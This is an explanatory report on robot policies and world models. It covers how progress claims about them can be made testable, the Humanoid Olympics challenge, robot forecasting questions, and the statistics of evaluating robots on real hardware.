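# Forecasting and testing near-term progress claims about robots and robot world models

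## Robot policies, world models and the claims made about them

In robot learning, engineers train the program that controls a robot on recorded examples instead of writing out its movements by hand. Two kinds of trained program dominate current work. A *policy* decides what the robot does next, while a *world model* predicts what will happen next, often given what the robot does. Companies and laboratories announce milestones for both, sometimes in the same press release. These announcements are hard to judge because a world model can be very good at predicting how a cup will fall even when no robot at the company can pick the cup up. Judging a milestone, or forecasting when the next one will come, therefore starts with working out exactly what the company or laboratory is claiming.

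### How a policy moves a cup

A robot arm on a table has a two-fingered gripper, one camera looking down at the scene and another on its wrist. It is told to "put the cup on the saucer". This is trivial for people but hard for robots. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the difficulty to the geometry of the scene, the dynamics of the moving hand, and the physical contact with the cup (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026).

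A policy turns an instruction and the current observation into an action. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines it by that function alone, whether it is a single neural network or a chain of modules. π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a fair example of the current design. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes in images from up to four cameras, with a few earlier frames from each, plus the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt. The network outputs an *action chunk* of fifty successive commands, which is one second of movement on a robot running at 50 commands a second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk computed from newer images. If somebody nudges the cup while the gripper is moving towards it, the policy therefore has a chance to correct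 itself within about half a second. Engineers call this closed-loop control. A *rollout* is one run of the policy from a given starting state, and most success rates in the field are calculated over rollouts.

The policy usually learns from demonstrations. An operator drives the arm at a distance (*teleoperation*), perhaps by moving a second "leader" arm, while a computer records each image together with the command that went with it. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the manual of an open-source robotics toolkit, gives the cycle as teleoperate, record, train, deploy. The simplest form of training is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the network's parameters θ until the recorded actions become as probable as possible given what the robot observed. For chunks of H actions the objective is

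$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

where D is the set of recorded trajectories, o the recent observations, a the actions, and C the instruction with any other context.

This objective causes two problems. Suppose a teapot stands in front of the cup, and half the demonstrators went round it to the left and half to the right. A network that averages their movements drives the gripper into the teapot. Newer policies avoid this by learning a distribution over whole movements and sampling one. The second problem, which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) calls sequential distribution shift, is harder to remove. Training measures errors in situations that the demonstrators got into, but a running policy gets into different ones. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the policy receives an image that no demonstration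 contained, so its next command is likely to be worse, and the drift grows. Fresh observations and extra demonstrations that start from the policy's own mistakes both help, but neither covers every unfamiliar situation. A low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence about how often the cup reaches the saucer.

Teleoperation is slow, so developers first train the network on broader and cheaper material (*pretraining*). A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, begins as a model of images and text and then learns to output robot actions. In π0.7, the inherited part has about 4 billion parameters and the part that generates movements has 860 million. The inherited part gives the robot some grasp of phrases like "the cup with the chipped handle", which may not appear in any demonstration. Developers also pretrain on video of people at work. For GR00T 2, a policy that the chipmaker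 NVIDIA released results for in November 2026, Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026) reports 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperated robots, or about 17 hours of head-mounted video for every hour of teleoperation.

*Fine-tuning* trains such a model further on a smaller dataset, for one task or one *embodiment* (a particular robot body with its joints, hands and sensors). Google DeepMind (2026) advertises a VLA that adapts to completely new embodiments with a few hours of data. What a test shows depends heavily on whether the company fine-tuned its model beforehand, and on what data. Ai and colleagues call some of π0.7's skills "out of the box", meaning that the model had no task-specific training after its general training, though the general training data included those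 tasks.

The term *zero-shot* needs the same care. It means that a robot did something without training on it, but what was new to the robot varies between claims. The start-up Dream Labs says in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) that its model controls unseen robots on unseen tasks in unseen places. That is about the broadest use of the term, although the offer is for two-armed robots with parallel grippers. When Ai and colleagues report zero-shot laundry folding, they mean that one robot folded a shirt with no laundry data of its own, but with plenty from other robots. The claim "The arm moved the cup zero-shot" is therefore incomplete without a statement of whether the cup, the kitchen, the arm or the task of moving cups was new.

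### Three things called a world model

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, has called "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and the literature bears Li out. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, count at least six different research objects that go by the name. For robots, three cover most of the ground. Two of them fit a single formula, which Zhang and colleagues write as

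$$y_{t+1} \sim p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid o_t, a_t)$$

Given the current observation and a candidate action, the model returns a distribution over what comes next. The two differ in what y is.

In a video world model, y is the next image, or a run of them. Give it a picture of the table and the commands that close the gripper on the cup and lift, and it generates a clip of the cup rising. People can watch the clip and judge it, and video to train on is plentiful. But many video generators take a text prompt and no motor commands at all, and the difference matters a good deal. Yu and colleagues put it in the notation of causal inference: a controller needs the probability of future observations given that the robot *does* a certain thing, P(o | h, do(a)), where h is the history so far, and not merely the probability of what usually follows, P(o | h). In most recorded clips a gripper that approaches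 a cup ends up holding it. A model that has learned only this will show the cup going up even when the commands close the gripper two centimetres to one side. The clip looks perfect and is wrong on the one point the controller cares about. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) accordingly treats models that take the action as an input as the most important class for robot control. (Where a video comes without motor commands, some developers infer a stand-in for them, a *latent action*, from the change between frames.)

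The second kind of world model predicts in a *latent space*, an internal numerical representation of the scene. An encoder E turns the image into a list of numbers, z = E(o), and the model predicts the next list from the current one and the action, without having to generate an image. The argument for this is that images contain many details irrelevant to the task, such as glaze, shadows and wallpaper, and that a network that must predict them all wastes capacity it could use to predict where the handle points. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC as examples that take actions as input and are used for planning. The drawback is that people cannot check the predictions by eye, so they will not easily notice if the encoder has discarded the fact that the cup is full.

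A *world action model* is a policy. It takes in the image and the instruction, and puts out a prediction of the coming seconds together with the commands that should bring them about:

$$(V, A) \sim p_{\psi}(\cdot \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where V is the predicted video, A the chunk of commands and ℓ the instruction. The action has moved from the input side to the output side. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, describe two ways of building one. Either a single model generates the video and the commands jointly, or it generates the video first and an *inverse dynamics* model then works out which commands would lead from each frame to the next. The two-step design can learn its video half from ordinary footage, but if the imagined cup passes through the rim of the saucer, the commands derived from it will be bad too.

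These categories overlap. Zhang and colleagues define a world action model as one that couples prediction with action while the robot is running, but their list includes designs that use video prediction only in training and can drop it afterwards. A system with this label therefore may not predict anything while it acts. A VLA, meanwhile, may use prediction. π0.7, for example, can use images from a small separate world model that show how the scene should look a few seconds later. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a single network that can run as a video generator, an action-conditioned world model or a policy, depending on its inputs and outputs.

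### What a world model is for

Planning is the oldest use of world models. The planner tries many candidate movements inside the model and picks one that the model predicts will leave the cup on the saucer. It sends the robot the first part of that movement, checks the result and plans again. The model must correctly predict how small changes in an action change the outcome, and its predictions must stay accurate for the length of the task.

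World models can also generate training data. NVIDIA built its DreamGen pipeline because demonstrations by teleoperation take so much labour. A video model generates a clip of an arm moving a cup in a kitchen that nobody has filmed. Software then recovers the matching commands from the clip, and a policy trains on both. A slightly odd shadow in the clip may do no harm, because the aim is to improve the policy.

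Developers also use world models to evaluate policies. The model generates a frame, the policy responds with an action, the model generates the result, and so on until the simulated task succeeds or fails. This saves robot time and avoids breakages, but it is useful only if policies that do better in the model also do better on real robots. Yu and colleagues warn that many models look strong when they continue from real footage but degrade sharply when they continue from their own predictions.

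A world action model controls the robot arm directly. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) adds another use, reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error inside the world model. A policy that practises in a flawed model may learn to exploit the flaw. For example, if simulated cups never slip, a careless grip will succeed in the model.

### Four kinds of claim

Claims of progress about these systems fall into four kinds.

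1. Prediction: the model predicts the physical world well.
2. Task: the robot can do a certain task.
3. Transfer: the skill carries over to new robots, objects or places.
4. Deployment: the system does useful work for somebody who relies on it.

Achieving one item on the list does not ensure the next, as the cup example shows. A model may correctly predict whether the cup will slip for any proposed grip, yet never generate one. To control a robot, a world model needs a planner or a policy, and even then the planner may be too slow, or the gripper's fingers too smooth for wet china. Success at the task also does not prove that a robot can predict the results of its actions. Most VLAs, as Lu and colleagues point out, go from observation to action without modelling what other actions would have led to.

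A robot arm that puts a cup on a saucer nearly every time in the laboratory where it learned may fail with a wine glass, or in a kitchen with low sun in the window. Switching to a different robot can be harder than switching to a different object. The robot on which Physical Intelligence tested transfer has longer and much heavier arms, mounted at the sides of the table, so it needs a different strategy for the same task.

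Even if the arm could transfer its skill to any cup in any kitchen and succeed 49 times out of 50, a café that moves 600 cups a day would lose about 12 of them daily and need someone on hand to sweep up and restart the machine. Whether that is useful work depends on speed, wages and the price of cups, none of which a transfer test measures. A robot can also be deployed without transferring to new settings, as when a factory arm lifts identical cups off the same conveyor for ten years.

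Evidence for one kind of claim is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Yu and colleagues call this claim/evidence mismatch and often find it in research papers, where researchers claim more about what their model is good for than the evaluation can establish. The mismatch can be even larger in product launches. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's post introducing GR00T 2, describes a class of model that lets robots anticipate how their actions will change their surroundings, gives success figures on a set of tasks, and says that skills transfer between robot bodies without robot demonstrations. Docca also reports that Foxconn is applying the model to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it, and the firm Nexuni is testing it on laundry. These three reports could all be true even if no robot using the model has yet done paid work.

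## Writing a milestone that can be shown false

Agility Robotics makes the humanoid robot Digit, and Boston Dynamics makes the humanoid Atlas. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), a reporter asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether these robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst said, "Not reliably," and Kuindersma did not think the problem was totally solved.

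A usable milestone for climbing stairs needs a stated set of staircases, a number of attempts and a pass mark, so that a trial can show it to be either true or false. Without these, "Digit can climb stairs" becomes true once Digit has climbed one staircase, and no number of later falls makes it false. One fall refutes "Digit can climb any stairs", but no number of successful climbs proves it.

### The parts of a testable milestone

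Two people who disagree about robots should be able to read a milestone and agree, before the trial, which results would count as a miss. For the robot arm that puts a cup on a saucer, the milestone has to specify ten things.

1. The task and the event that counts as success. For instance, the cup must stand upright and unbroken on the saucer five seconds after the gripper lets go.
2. The objects and places: which cups, which tables, what lighting, and who chooses them.
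3. What the developers may use in training, and whether that includes this cup and this table.
4. Human help. This covers teleoperation, but also the remote operator who takes over when the robot gets stuck and the engineer who nudges the cup back within reach.
5. The time limit, which is easiest to judge as a multiple of the time a person needs.
6. The number of attempts, and whether all of them count.
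7. The share of attempts that must succeed.
8. Who judges, and what the judge gets to see.
9. The deadline, both for the trial and for publishing the evidence.
10. What happens if the evidence is missing or unclear.

Companies leave out the sixth item more often than they should, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and its makers film *n* independent attempts, the chance that they end up with at least one good video is

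$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A robot that fails nine times in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, and one success is enough for a good video. Even if the video has no cuts and the robot has no hidden operator, a viewer may learn almost nothing about how often the robot succeeds.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, then at Robust AI, published a list of fifteen household tasks for robots and demonstrated them himself. Holson explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that the list was partly a challenge and partly a prediction. Robots at the time could do impressive things with cameras, simple grippers and modest precision, but they had no sense of touch. Holson looked for tasks that would force developers beyond those limits. He expected robots to complete the bronze tasks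 within a month or two, the silver and gold tasks over the following six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Open a door with a round knob | Enter through a self-closing push door with a lever handle | *Go through a self-closing lever-handle door while holding it open* |
| Laundry | *Fold an inside-out T-shirt* | *Turn a sock inside out* | Turn an inside-out dress shirt the right way and hang it up |
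| Basic tools | *Clean a window with spray and paper towels* | *Make a peanut butter sandwich* | *Use a key* |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | *Pick up dog mess with a bag* | Peel an orange |
| Wet and slippery | *Wipe a countertop* | *Clean peanut butter off the robot's own fingers* | *Wash a greasy pan* |

(Italics mark the ten tasks that Physical Intelligence went on to demonstrate.)

Many of the tasks were based on guesses about what hardware robots lacked, which Holson sets out in a passage that appears in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Spreading peanut butter and wiping glass were supposed to need force feedback, because the robot has to press hard enough but no harder. Handling a key or inverting a sock was supposed to need a hand with many fingers, and cleaning the gripper was supposed to need a robot that could safely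 get wet. Other tasks were hard for simpler reasons. A self-closing door pushes back while the robot is still in the doorway. With a bag, the robot has to separate an edge that clings to itself, then get the bag over its gripper. To peel an orange, it has to keep track of which parts still have peel and avoid crushing the fruit.

Physical Intelligence answered on 22 December, about three and a half months later. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company's engineers fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, an earlier relative of π0.7, on demonstrations of each task. Most tasks needed under nine hours of data. The sock task needed about eight hours, or 176 successful demonstrations according to Understanding AI (2026). The company demonstrated a gold-medal task in three of the five events and a silver-medal task in the other two. The dress shirt task was physically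 impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. The robot peeled an orange with a metal tool, but the company called this a rule violation and did not count it. Scientific American puts the total at eleven tasks instead of ten, and including the orange would explain the difference.

The robots succeeded in an average of 52% of attempts across the tasks. Average task progress, which gives partial credit, was 72%. On almost every task the robot took four to ten times as long as a person, according to Understanding AI. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no previous training on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, which is good evidence that the earlier robot training mattered, and better evidence of this than the medals are.

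Holson was therefore wrong about both the timing and the hardware. The robots managed with cameras and pincer grippers, without force sensors, many-fingered hands or special protection from water. In Holson's words, the list "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only robots and simple manipulators". Holson told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist sits close enough to the fingers to show how the rubber and the object deform, and the policy can infer the forces from that. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife bending down and crushing the bread.

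A robot could complete the tasks without touch or dexterous hands, so success showed that it could do the tasks, but not that it had acquired either capability. Any milestone meant to reveal an underlying capability carries this risk, because developers are free to find another way to meet it.

### What a medal established

To win a medal, an entrant had to send Holson an uncut video of a robot doing the task in no more than ten times as long as a person would take. A medal was therefore evidence that a robot had done the task at least once within that time. It was also stronger evidence than a company's own demonstration, because someone outside the company had chosen the tasks and published them beforehand, so Physical Intelligence could not pick fifteen tasks that its robots were already good at.

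Holson set no minimum success rate. The 52% is known because the company chose to report it, and a rival with a success rate of 5% could have won the same medals. If the rules had required nine successes in ten on every task, the same results would have counted as a miss. Holson also set no limit on training data and did not require teams to change the sock, the table or the lamp between training and filming. Holson told Scientific American that the policy might not work with a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

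A headline that a robot has "won gold" for tool use also does not imply that it can do the lower-medal tasks. Physical Intelligence won gold for a door task, but *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Holson's January 2026 follow-up, still listed the silver medal for a push door as unclaimed. Physical Intelligence thought the silver-medal sandwich task was harder than the gold-medal key task.

The key task also shows how a gap in a milestone's wording goes unnoticed until someone uses it. In Holson's demonstration a person hands over the key, but Physical Intelligence had its robot pick the key up off a table and turn it around with both grippers. Holson accepted this and added a stricter version to the unclaimed list, in which somebody drops the key into one of the robot's hands and the robot must get it into the lock without using the other hand.

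A later claim, from April 2026, is harder to assess. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Xingdong Era had come first in three tasks, including peeling an orange by hand. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the company's time for the orange as 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence, which used a tool. The lock took 49 seconds, compared with 66, and the company used 120 demonstrations for the sock, compared with 176. If the orange video meets the rules, it fills one of the gaps that Holson listed in January. But neither report gives a success rate or cites a ruling by Holson, and the meaning of "first place" is unclear because the contest awards medals for completing a task and does not rank entrants by speed.

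### The harder set

By January 2026 entrants had finished nearly all the original tasks, about a year and three months earlier than Holson expected. Holson published fifteen more:

- Eggs: catch one thrown from at least three feet away, cook one sunny side up and plate it, separate a yolk using the shell.
- Tools: clean up a large ketchup spill, hammer in a nail, wind and throw a yo-yo.
- Bedroom: make a bed, put on a fitted sheet, put on a duvet cover.
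- Fingertips: open a granola bar, turn to page 67 of a paperback held in the hand, sort a poker hand without showing it.
- Whole body: carry a coffee table through a door with a person, take out the rubbish, get into a car and buckle up.

Several of these tasks need speed, which no task in the first set did. Cooking the egg and taking out the rubbish each need a long sequence of steps to go right.

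The wording also improved in the January rules. Some readers had complained that the earlier cleaning tasks rewarded a robot for waving a sponge about, so the new rule is that no ketchup residue may remain on the counter. In the nail task, the head must be flush with the wood. A robot may take up to ten times as long as a human, which is 46 minutes for the duvet cover. The first round had required video at real speed, but companies were so reluctant to provide it that Holson allowed sped-up footage in the January rules.

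Around the start of September 2026, Understanding AI's author knew of no announced solution to any of the fifteen. Nature's news report *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (27 August 2026) is consistent with this, describing humanoid robots that broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. The lack of a winner is weak evidence that robots cannot do these things, since companies may not have tried. Holson attached no dates to the new list, so no outcome could show it to be wrong. A forecast that could be shown false would be "No entrant will have put on a duvet cover under these rules by 30 June 2027."

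### Two questions on forecasting sites

Forecasting sites eventually have to settle their questions, so question writers usually try harder than a company's press office to specify what would count as meeting a milestone. Questions about general-purpose robots are still hard to write.

One question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, is whether a reliable, general household robot will exist before 2030. Mantic's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st* reproduces the question's full text, parts of which are quite precise. A chore counts as a failure if a person would have to step in to get it done even passably. The robot may fail at most 5% of the time and take up to five times as long as people do.

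The requirement that the robot be proficient in "at least 5 of these complete chores" is ambiguous about what counts as one chore. Six lettered headings follow: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plants and pets. If each heading is one chore, the robot can skip only one of them, so a robot that excels at everything except plant and pet care would fall short. If each activity under a heading is a chore, vacuuming, sweeping, mopping, dusting and tidying already make five, so a robot that is good only at cleaning would meet the requirement. A forecaster could reasonably give these two readings very different probabilities.

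The 5% limit applies "on average". A robot that fails 1% of the time at four chores and 20% of the time at the fifth averages 4.8% and passes, although its owner would probably stop using it for the fifth. The text sets two standards of quality. Results must match or beat those of most humans, yet a chore counts as a failure only if it falls below "a minimum level of satisfaction". A wearable but badly ironed shirt would meet the second standard but not the first. Testimonials can serve as evidence, and the question's author will make the final decision using "my discretion".

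On Metaculus, 112 forecasters have answered the other question, whether a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. The headline doesn't specify whether that price includes a subscription, a computer or installation, which a buyer may also have to pay for. Understanding AI notes that a robot's sticker price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it.

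"Capable of learning new tasks via video" is much looser. It could mean that the owner shows the robot a clip of somebody watering a plant and the robot then waters the plant, or that the developer trained the robot on video before selling it, which is already common practice. Even on the first, narrower reading, somebody has to decide how many new tasks are enough and how often the robot must succeed. In late August 2026 the start-up Skild AI said that its S1 model could do a new task of up to ten minutes after a single video demonstration. If a customer installs such a model on a cheap robot from another manufacturer, it is unclear whether a robot with that ability counts as "commercially available" or whether only its parts do.

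Forecasters on the site appear to have noticed that the question is loose. The list of key factors beside it includes "Resolution criteria uncertainties", tagged as making a positive outcome more likely, perhaps because somebody reasoned that a loose question is easier to satisfy. A probability on such a question combines an estimate of what robots will do with an estimate of what the person who resolves it will accept, and a reader cannot separate the two.

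### "Robots will do household chores by 2027"

This sentence is typical of what executives say on stage, and nearly every part of it can be read in more than one way. In one sense the claim is already true, because robot vacuum cleaners have done a household chore for years. "By 2027" strictly means before 1 January 2027, but many speakers mean some time during that year. The version below uses the later deadline, the end of 2027.

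*Will one model of robot, in an independent trial that ends by 31 December 2027, complete at least 90% of its attempts at each of three chores in twenty homes new to it?*

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Task and success event | (a) Load the dishes from a meal for four into the dishwasher and start it. (b) Fold twenty dry garments and put them in the drawers the resident named. (c) Put away fifteen objects lying on the living-room floor. An attempt succeeds if every item is in its place and nothing is broken. |
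| Objects and places | The residents' own belongings, in twenty homes that the organiser draws by lot from volunteers in two cities. The company learns the addresses on the day. |
| Training | Any data, except from these homes. A resident may show the robot around for thirty minutes and give spoken instructions. |
| Human help | None during an attempt, on site or remote. Any intervention makes the attempt a failure. The organiser monitors the robot's network traffic. |
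| Time limit | Five times as long as the resident took over the same chore. |
| Attempts | Three per chore in each home, on different days: 60 per chore and 180 in all. Every attempt counts. |
| Threshold | 54 successes out of 60 on each chore separately. |
| Judge | Two raters with no financial tie to the company, working from uncut video, and a third if they disagree. |
| Deadline | Last attempt by 31 December 2027, full results public by 31 March 2028. |
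| Unclear evidence | The question resolves NO if nobody publishes a trial that meets these conditions. |

Testing each chore separately removes the averaging problem in the Manifold question. The figures of 60 and 54 are a compromise between cost and statistical precision, and another author might reasonably choose different ones.

The last row has a price. A forecaster now has to estimate whether anybody will run the trial at all:

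$$P(\text{YES}) = P(\text{trial}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{trial})$$

If a question resolves NO when no trial takes place, a forecaster who thinks a trial has a 20% chance of happening, and that the best robot would have a 30% chance of passing it, should answer 6%. A reader who sees only the 6% may think the forecaster has a very low opinion of the robots. The question writer can ask separately whether a qualifying trial will take place, or cancel the question if none does. But cancelling lets a company that privately expects to fail avoid a NO by not taking part.

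Even with every field filled in, a company could pass by training only for these three chores. The rules exclude data from the twenty test homes, but the company could still film dishwashers and laundry in five hundred others. A robot that passed this way might be unable to make a bed, and few people would say it did "household chores" in the sense the executive intended. The organiser could make such narrow training harder by publishing a list of thirty chores and choosing three at random on the day of the test.

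The company could also restrict which homes take part. According to Understanding AI, 1X, which aims to put legged humanoids into homes, told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children cannot join its testing programme. This is a sensible safety measure, but in a trial it would exclude many of the homes with the most cluttered floors. If the company also excluded homes with pets or narrow hallways, its robot might pass in twenty tidy flats. Counting each refused home as nine failed attempts would address this, but it would also give a cautious company good reason not to enter the trial.

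### What strict criteria cost

Each of these repairs makes the trial more informative but less likely to happen. Holson asked only for an email with a link to a video, and he had a serious entry within months. If the rules had required twenty homes and independent raters, probably nobody would have entered in December 2025, and the public would have learned less about what robots could do. Holson made a smaller trade-off of the same kind when he gave in over sped-up video.

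A milestone can also include a precise condition that is irrelevant to the claim being tested. The Manifold question resolves YES only if a robot can get around "multi-level spaces", which rules out most robots on wheels. Yet Holson favours a wheeled base with arms and a head for the home, because a humanoid that loses power falls over. In a single-storey house, the wheeled robot's inability to climb stairs wouldn't matter. Similarly, the ban on tools for peeling an orange makes sense in a test of fingertips but not in a test of kitchen help, where a person is free to use a knife.

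A stricter milestone can also be more relevant. The ketchup rule is stricter than the old countertop task and closer to what people want, because it is checked by looking at the counter rather than by judging the robot's movements. Conditions on the result are usually more likely to stay relevant than conditions on the method. For example, someone who wants the housework done has no reason to care whether the robot can feel the sponge. A milestone meant to forecast touch sensing should ask about touch sensors directly.

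The discretion that the Manifold author reserves helps protect against a company that exploits the letter of the rules. It works better if the judge publishes rulings on a few borderline cases beforehand, such as a robot that does everything except stairs, so that forecasters know how the judge will use that discretion. If the budget allows, an organiser can also pair the strict question with a broad one, and ask the residents of the twenty homes a month later whether they would keep the robot. If the robot passes the trial but most residents send it back, the next version of the criteria needs to cover their reasons for returning it.

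## Measuring robots on real hardware

To pass the household trial above, a robot must complete at least 54 of its 60 attempts at each of three chores. If attempts are independent, a robot with a long-run success rate of exactly 90% reaches 54 on any one chore about 61% of the time, and on all three only about 22% of the time. A robot with a long-run rate of 95% passes all three about 91% of the time. The pass mark is harder to meet than it looks because the count varies by chance even when the robot stays the same.

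Luck affects test results more in robotics than in most of AI, because researchers can run fewer trials. Each attempt on a real robot takes minutes, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards.

### What 18 successes in 20 attempts show

Suppose the arm puts the cup on the saucer in 18 attempts out of 20. The observed rate, p̂, is 90%. The textbook margin of error puts the true rate between 77% and 103%, which is impossible at the top end. Statisticians usually prefer the Wilson interval for small samples, which keeps every true rate that the result does not contradict at the chosen level of confidence:

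$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 18 successes in 20 the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. An arm at the bottom of that range fails with three cups in ten, and an arm at the top fails with three in a hundred. The interval narrows slowly as attempts accumulate:

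| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* makes the same point with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a slightly more cautious method. When the observed success rate is 90%, the interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 rollouts and from 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030.

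High reliability is more expensive still. To show with 95% confidence that the arm succeeds at least 99% of the time, the laboratory needs a run of successes so long that an arm at exactly 99% would manage it no more than one time in twenty:

$$0.99^{\,n}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that a robot arm succeeds at least 99% of the time, a laboratory needs 299 successes in a row. If the arm fails once, the laboratory needs 473 attempts in total to make the same claim. Twenty straight successes rule out only true success rates below about 86%, though a video of them would be very persuasive.

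Most published tests are far too small for claims like these. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed thirteen well-known papers on robot policies from 2023 to 2025 and found that they usually ran 10 to 20 attempts per task. None reported a confidence interval or a paired statistical test. The paper on GR00T N1, an early version of NVIDIA's policy, tested five objects three times each.

The reason is mostly the time that real-robot trials take. The start-up Pantograph needed six robots and a day and a half to run 160 trials of two general-purpose AI models, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. At that pace, 299 attempts would occupy all six robots for nearly three days, and the first failure would extend the test. This is one reason developers would like to predict the scores with a world model instead.

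### Comparing two policies

Laboratories more often want to know which of two policies is better, and this usually takes even more attempts. If one policy succeeds 18 times in 20 and another 14 times in 20, the gap is 20 percentage points, but two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time.

Pairing the attempts helps. The laboratory places the same cup in the same spot and runs each policy once. A pair in which both succeed, or both fail, gives no information about which policy is better, so the calculation depends on the share of pairs in which only one succeeds, $p_d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory needs about

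$$N\approx\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_d}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

pairs, where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84. For a gap of five points, with the policies disagreeing on 10% to 25% of pairs, this gives about 310 to 780 pairs. Arkhangelskiy prints this formula but gives the answer as 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts. That figure fits only if it counts the rollouts of both policies separately.

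These calculations also assume independent attempts. In the household trial, the robot makes three attempts at each chore in each of twenty homes. If one kitchen has a dishwasher with an awkward handle, the robot will probably fail there all three times. Survey statisticians correct for this with a design effect,

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of attempts in each home and ρ the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, D is 2, and the 60 attempts carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. More homes with fewer attempts in each would make better use of the same budget.

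Stopping early can also produce a false winner. A laboratory that checks the score after every few attempts, and stops once its own policy is clearly ahead, will sometimes stop on a lead that more attempts would have erased. Snyder and colleagues (2025) designed a test called STEP for stopping early without this error. Without such a test, a laboratory has to fix the number of attempts beforehand.

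### Blind tests in the same session

Running more attempts does not correct for test conditions that favour one policy. On the test station that Arkhangelskiy used, an arm moved objects from one bin to another while a camera recorded from one side. When the destination bin was on the same side as the camera, GR00T N1.6 completed 57.8% of the work and π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, completed 51.1%. When it was on the opposite side, the source bin partly blocked the camera's view, and GR00T fell to 35.6% while π0.5 fell only to 45.0%.

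A laboratory that used only the first arrangement would have ranked GR00T higher, and one that used only the second would have ranked π0.5 higher. If someone had moved the camera between testing one policy and testing the other, the gap could have been even larger and would have had little to do with the policies.

The remedy is to alternate the policies within one session on the same robot. Software chooses at random which policy runs next, so changes in the light, a warming motor or a wearing gripper affect all the policies about equally. The operator resets the objects and starts each run without knowing which policy is in control. This *blinding* matters because operators make many small decisions that could favour a policy they like, such as exactly where to put the cup, when to press the stop button and whether a cup resting on the saucer's rim counts as a success.

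*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros et al., 2025), from Toyota Research Institute, is the usual template for such a test. "Large behavior model" is the institute's name for a policy trained on many manipulation tasks at once. The study tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a policy better at a particular one by comparing pretrained policies with policies trained from scratch on the single task.

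For a typical condition (one policy on one task), the researchers ran 50 rollouts on a real robot and 200 in simulation, with blinded comparisons in the same session. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the total at 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated rollouts. For each success rate, the researchers plotted how plausible every possible value was given the results. They also scored partial completion and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, a laboratory that makes twenty comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one false difference.

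The fine-tuned pretrained policies did better overall than the single-task ones and needed less data to learn a new task. This is stronger evidence for pretraining than the usual 10 or 20 attempts could give. But even with 50 attempts, the confidence interval around a 90% success rate is about 17 points wide, so the real-robot trials could not have separated policies that differed by only a few points on one task. The 200 simulated attempts narrow the interval to about eight points, but they measure success only in a simulator. The results also come from Toyota's own policies and robots, and another laboratory's pretraining might help more or less.

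### Adding time to the result

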